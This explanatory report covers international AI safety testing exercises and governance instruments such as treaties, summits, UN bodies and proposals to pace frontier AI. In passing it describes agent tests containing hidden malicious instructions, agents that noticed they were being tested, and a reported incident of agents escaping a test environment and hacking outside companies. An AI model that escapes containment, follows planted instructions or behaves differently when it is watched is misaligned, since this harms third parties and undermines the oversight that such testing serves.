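The reading scores differed for another reason. No institute had made a mistake, but each prompted the model differently. The British institute gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporean institute added four examples. The American institute asked it to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. How much help to give depends on the purpose of the test. Testers checking whether a model could help criminals should try to get its best performance, because criminals will refine their prompts too, but a test of how well it serves ordinary customers should use the kind of prompts customers write. Two countries could therefore honestly report scores nine points apart because their tests had different purposes.

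The institutes agreed beforehand on the prompts for the hacking tests in the second exercise. This made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Translation can change the test

The second exercise covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

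A correctly translated prompt can still be a bad test in another country. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. An answer that helps someone republish the poem could therefore be acceptable in Canada but not in Britain, even if both testers follow the same scoring guide.

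Translation was harder in the third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Translators had to change the tools as well as the instructions. If they translated a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could fail to find that person.

Such failures can lower or raise safety scores. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it. It could fail an innocent task by refusing or by being unable to finish, and agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The low pass rates therefore don't mean that the agents did harm in every task they failed. Some tasks also contained hidden malicious instructions, for example in a file the agent had to read, and an agent could pass these because it failed to understand the instructions.

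The Canadian team found that agents that went along with a harmful request often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they could not use the translated tools. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved.

The report even gives two different English pass rates for one model, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, and does not explain the difference. The teams may have treated unclassifiable cases differently. For example, 89 passes would be 57.1% of all 156 tasks, but 60.1% if a team left out eight tasks that reviewers could not classify.

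### Automated judges and human reviewers

Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so the institutes had other AI models score them before human reviewers checked the answers. In the second exercise, the human and automated scores differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. In four of the ten languages, they differed on 5% or less.

The automated judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one test, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

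Agents were harder to judge. Seah and colleagues report that, of two automated judges, one disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Disagreement between human reviewers and an automated judge could change a country's conclusion about an agent's safety. Suppose human reviewers pass an agent on 72 of 156 tasks, or 46%. An automated judge disagrees on 36 tasks, passing 30 that the humans failed and failing 6 that they passed. It would therefore pass the agent on 96 tasks, or 62%. A country that used only the automated judge would think the agent was much safer than a country that used human reviewers would.

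Human scores are also an imperfect standard. Most languages in the second exercise had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the third exercise, reviewers disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A more detailed scoring guide would help with such cases, but countries with different privacy laws might want different guides.

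### Settings, repeated attempts and faulty software

The hacking part of the third exercise measured the effect of test settings most directly. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested whether two models, labelled E and F, could find text hidden in deliberately vulnerable computer systems. They ran ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time.

One setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set of tasks fell by 39%, while Model F's changed little. (The report's summary swaps the two models, but its detailed results show that E was the sensitive one.) The testers had also limited Model F's choice of words through two other settings, which may explain the difference. Two laboratories can therefore use the same temperature and still run different tests, and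 readers can't tell unless the laboratories publish the other settings too.

Other changes mattered less than the testers had expected. Models solved almost no extra tasks when the testers doubled the amount of text they could process per task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words). Removing a tool had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents found workarounds. Without the tool for running Python programs, for example, they ran Python from the command line.

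Testers can report very different results for the same model if they score repeated attempts differently. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not on others. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, a tester who averages the attempts reports 30%, while a tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success has a 97% chance of recording the task as solved. The average is more useful for judging reliability, and counting any success is more useful for judging the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

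Some failures came from the test itself. The testers found signs of faulty software or missing files in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Every country that used this task would have the same problem, so their results could agree and still be wrong. In the pilot, Singapore found the problem with its score because the other institutes had set up the test differently. This is a good argument for letting institutes keep some of their own methods, as long as they publish them and compare results.

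### Who can check a result

To check another country's result, a country also needs to be able to run the test itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools.

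The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Canada's case suggests that national wealth does not fully explain them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also make the exercises better evidence for mutual recognition. Singapore ran most of the language tests itself, so those results are better evidence of how one method works in different languages than of whether separate testers agree.

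Access is harder to arrange for a model that its developer has not released. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested two such models for limited periods, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. On the Anthropic model they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This let them test more in the time they had, but it did not check whether two institutes would get the same result.

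### From exercises to guidance in 2026

In January 2026, South Korea and Singapore published a smaller joint test of AI agents on 12 everyday tasks in areas such as customer service. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), Singapore AISI's summary of the fuller report, explains that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle sensitive data. A regulator that checked only whether the task was done correctly would miss the mishandled data.

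Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise by the whole network after July 2025. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise. The network has instead concentrated on written guidance. In February the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reported that members agreed testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work and should state how uncertain their results are. Discussions with industry had not settled how flexible a standard report form should be.

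The network completed its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for independent testers and covers how to make settings and scoring comparable. The guidance addresses the problems that the pilot exposed, but no regulator has to accept a foreign result just because the tester followed it. Members plan to work on agents next.

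The exercises are also a weak guide to the most capable models of late 2026, because the named models date from 2024 and all can be downloaded. Some agents in the third exercise detected that they were in a simulation, and one completed a harmful task while warning that such simulations needed care. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, several countries could get the same reassuring result and all be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

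China is outside the network, so the network's exercises cannot show whether Chinese and American testers would agree. Some people in China are interested in finding out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate safety tests so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Zeng works at Beijing's AI safety institute. A first step could be to repeat the pilot's maths test, which would reveal no secrets because it uses public questions and a public model.

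## Treaties, declarations and forums: who takes part and what it binds them to

China is outside the network that runs joint tests of AI models, but in February 2026 it endorsed the same declaration on AI as the United States. But signing a declaration can mean very little. The table compares the main international instruments by who has joined, what participants have to do, who checks that they do it, and what has changed as a result.

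| Instrument, December 2026 | Who has joined | What they have to do | Who checks | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 47 governments, by the 2024 count | Nothing legally; they promise their best efforts | An OECD committee reviews the principles every few years | Several laws share a definition of AI |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) and reporting scheme (2025) | The G7; 25 organisations had reported by May 2026 | Nothing legally; organisations describe their own practices | Nobody certifies the reports | Some companies publish comparable reports |
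| Council of Europe Framework Convention (opened 2024) | 21 signatories; only the EU had ratified by October 2026 | Once it is in force, keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties, once it is in force | No binding effect yet |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members; 163 countries sent delegations | Nothing | Nobody; the panel assesses the science | A first report and a first meeting |
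| AI summits (since 2023) | 91 countries and organisations endorsed the 2026 declaration | Nothing legally | Nobody | Early summits led to a scientific report and joint testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 founding countries | Cooperate, mainly on development | China describes it as a platform for cooperation | Too early to tell |

### Principles and company reports

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for AI and five recommendations for national policy. It has no legal force, but governments that adopt it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. In 2024 the OECD added that jurisdictions should work together on "interoperable governance and policy environments". An OECD committee must report on the principles by 2029 and at least once a decade after that. The committee's 2024 report concluded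 that governments were implementing the principles, but the committee had itself proposed them.

The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* counts more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles, in over 70 jurisdictions, by May 2023. Fewer than 50 governments have adopted the principles, so some of those jurisdictions never did, and the count cannot show how many would have acted anyway. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer effect. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use wording close to the version the OECD adopted in November 2023. Companies still have different duties in different places, but they can expect more agreement on what counts as AI.

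The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code in 2023 for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which organisations publish reports on how they follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, still counted 25 reporting organisations in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, so the scheme had apparently not grown in about a year.

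The OECD then launched a simpler version, with separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to take part, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to join the first round, were not on this list but can still submit reports at any time.

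A Hiroshima report could save a company work if several governments accepted it in place of their own forms, but none of them has to. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD says that listing an organisation does not endorse or certify it, so a French hospital that reads a developer's report is still relying on the developer's own account.

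### A treaty that needs four more ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European countries, separate from the EU. It opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join, and the signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty binds a country only after that country ratifies it and it enters into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification in October 2026, by the EU on 15 May.

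The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, had ratified on 5 December 2026, the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its start until 1 April 2027.

The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also mostly excludes research on systems that have not yet been made available for use. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally while remaining largely outside the treaty's scope.

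Each government can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Ratification therefore adds little to what a company selling AI in the EU already has to do. Two countries could comply with the convention and still have very different rules for the same hiring tool.

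Once the treaty is in force, governments will have to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. They must also have independent oversight at home. The convention creates no court, so a country that neglected its duties would mainly face criticism from the other parties.

### Summits and the United Nations

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration by 28 countries and the EU. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced one that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed. The New Delhi declaration contains no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics called it too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The United States signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris one a year earlier (Brookings,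 *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*).

Earlier summits had more practical results. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments agreed to build the network of testing institutes, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

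The panel presented its first report at the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. In a private discussion of the summer's meetings, which the paper summarises, some experts and officials saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

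The Geneva chairs found agreement on four broad points, including the need for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments took on no new duties by attending. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so they could still be serving after the forum meant to discuss their findings has ended.

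### Why governments disagree

The United States objects to international bodies that make or supervise rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House's science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argues that governance should fit the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He also thinks that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

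This argument works better for a hiring tool than for a model that could help someone in another country build a weapon. The United States is also open to some compatibility. In the same speech, Kratsios announced an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents and offered other countries American technology as part of an "interoperable AI ecosystem". If many countries buy the same systems, some technical differences between those countries will shrink without a treaty.

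The EU bases its approach on fundamental rights. When the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, supporters presented it as a way to bring the EU's AI policy into an internationally recognised framework, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People can hold their governments to a treaty about rights and democracy, but governments that do not share those values will find it harder to join.

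In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) would start with a treaty that leaves out human rights and deals only with preventing a global catastrophe, which governments of every kind want to avoid. Companies would need a contract with a new organisation to run the most capable APIs, the interfaces through which other software reaches an AI model, and could lose access if they broke its rules. Bayer concedes that a disconnected system could still do harm through people. The plan would also do little about a model that anyone can download and run without an outside API. American and Chinese rivalry is strongest over the most capable models, so leaving out human rights might not bring the two countries much closer to agreement.

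China stresses national sovereignty and economic development. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI. At the UN, China urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions, as a "core issue". Both China and the United States appeal to sovereignty, but the United States uses it to argue against the UN bodies, while China supports them.

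China has also founded an organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the organisation as a response to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide".

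Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw more "optics" than clear commitments, noted that no Western countries had joined, and said that few African countries had. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African members, about a third of the total but less than a fifth of Africa's countries. Some participants thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing downloadable models than through diplomacy.

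Membership of the Chinese-led and American-led groups overlaps. Kazakhstan is a founding member of China's organisation, and in June it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, minerals and AI. Governments can benefit from both sides as long as neither makes them choose.

Many lower-income countries complain instead that they live with rules and technology that others designed. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven major international AI initiatives it examined. At the February vote, Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. It asked for international frameworks that give poorer countries a fair say in governing AI, according to the United Nations.

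The complaint is fair about the Hiroshima code, which seven rich countries and the EU agreed on. It is weaker against the Global Dialogue, where every UN member can speak, but the Dialogue does not make rules. Taking part also does not give a country computers or experts. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

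### Coordinating the pace of development

In 2026 the debate widened from rules for AI products to how fast companies develop the technology. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signatories, Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

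The letter asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories believe these tools do not exist yet. The letter does not demand an immediate slowdown.

In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pace of development, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Such an agreement might need special legal permission, because American competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. The same month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*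 (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Most are matters for Congress, but a slowdown that also binds foreign rivals would need an agreement between states.

| Part of the 2026 proposals | Domestic law or international agreement? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories | Domestic law |
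| Government power to block risky training | Domestic law, for training that the government can reach |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Domestic law for American laboratories; an agreement if foreign ones are to wait too |
| Tools for checking whether laboratories keep to a slower pace | Countries can develop them alone or together, but need an agreement to use them on each other |
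| A shared view of which dangers justify slowing down | International agreement |

Suppose American laboratories are 180 days ahead of Chinese ones, and only the American ones have to wait with each new generation of models. If each wait sets them back a full 90 days, their lead disappears after two generations. If it sets them back 60 days, the lead disappears after three. The real loss would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models, and rivals that learn from American models would slow down too. A country with a long lead can therefore start alone, but the waits will be harder to justify as its lead shrinks.

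The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September AI talks to define urgent safety concerns and explore sharing research. This would be a much smaller step than a treaty, and neither government would have to slow down first.

Amodei's plan goes well beyond current federal policy. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

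One reason for this reception is that people with opposite views on regulation suspect regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had argued in September for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of a system of government approvals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company winning the race design the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

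The objection is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. The costs of testing and resident evaluators are mostly fixed, so they could protect Anthropic from new competitors unless the law exempts small developers. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would slow the leading company and give its rivals time to catch up. However, an agreement among the leading countries could look like capture to the rest. If the United States and China set a pace and also restricted who may train the largest models, other countries would again have to accept rules they did not write.

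Liability, which Sacks prefers, does not create an approval agency that companies could capture. But it pays out only after the harm is done, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn considered too late in a catastrophe. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026.

### First step or substitute?

A vague agreement can lead to a strict one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Similarly, after AI companies promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks, California imposed a comparable legal duty in SB 53, although its legislators may have had other reasons for doing so.

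There is much less sign of this between countries. The summit declarations have attracted more signatories since 2023 without adding obligations. The Hiroshima code still has no outside verification three years after the G7 agreed on it, and Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their June 2026 texts. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where it rejected global governance, so signing a declaration is weak evidence that a government will later accept obligations.

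Countries are also least prepared where binding rules would matter most. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The sample does not represent the whole world, but it shows that countries can have AI institutions without the means to check what companies do.

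Declarations are a substitute for binding rules only if governments would otherwise have agreed to more. That seems unlikely for a global treaty while the United States opposes one. It is more plausible for domestic law, because a minister can point to an international declaration instead of passing a law. The convention will be a useful test. The governments that signed it have already accepted its text, so disagreement over the wording will not be a good excuse if four more of them do not ratify it.
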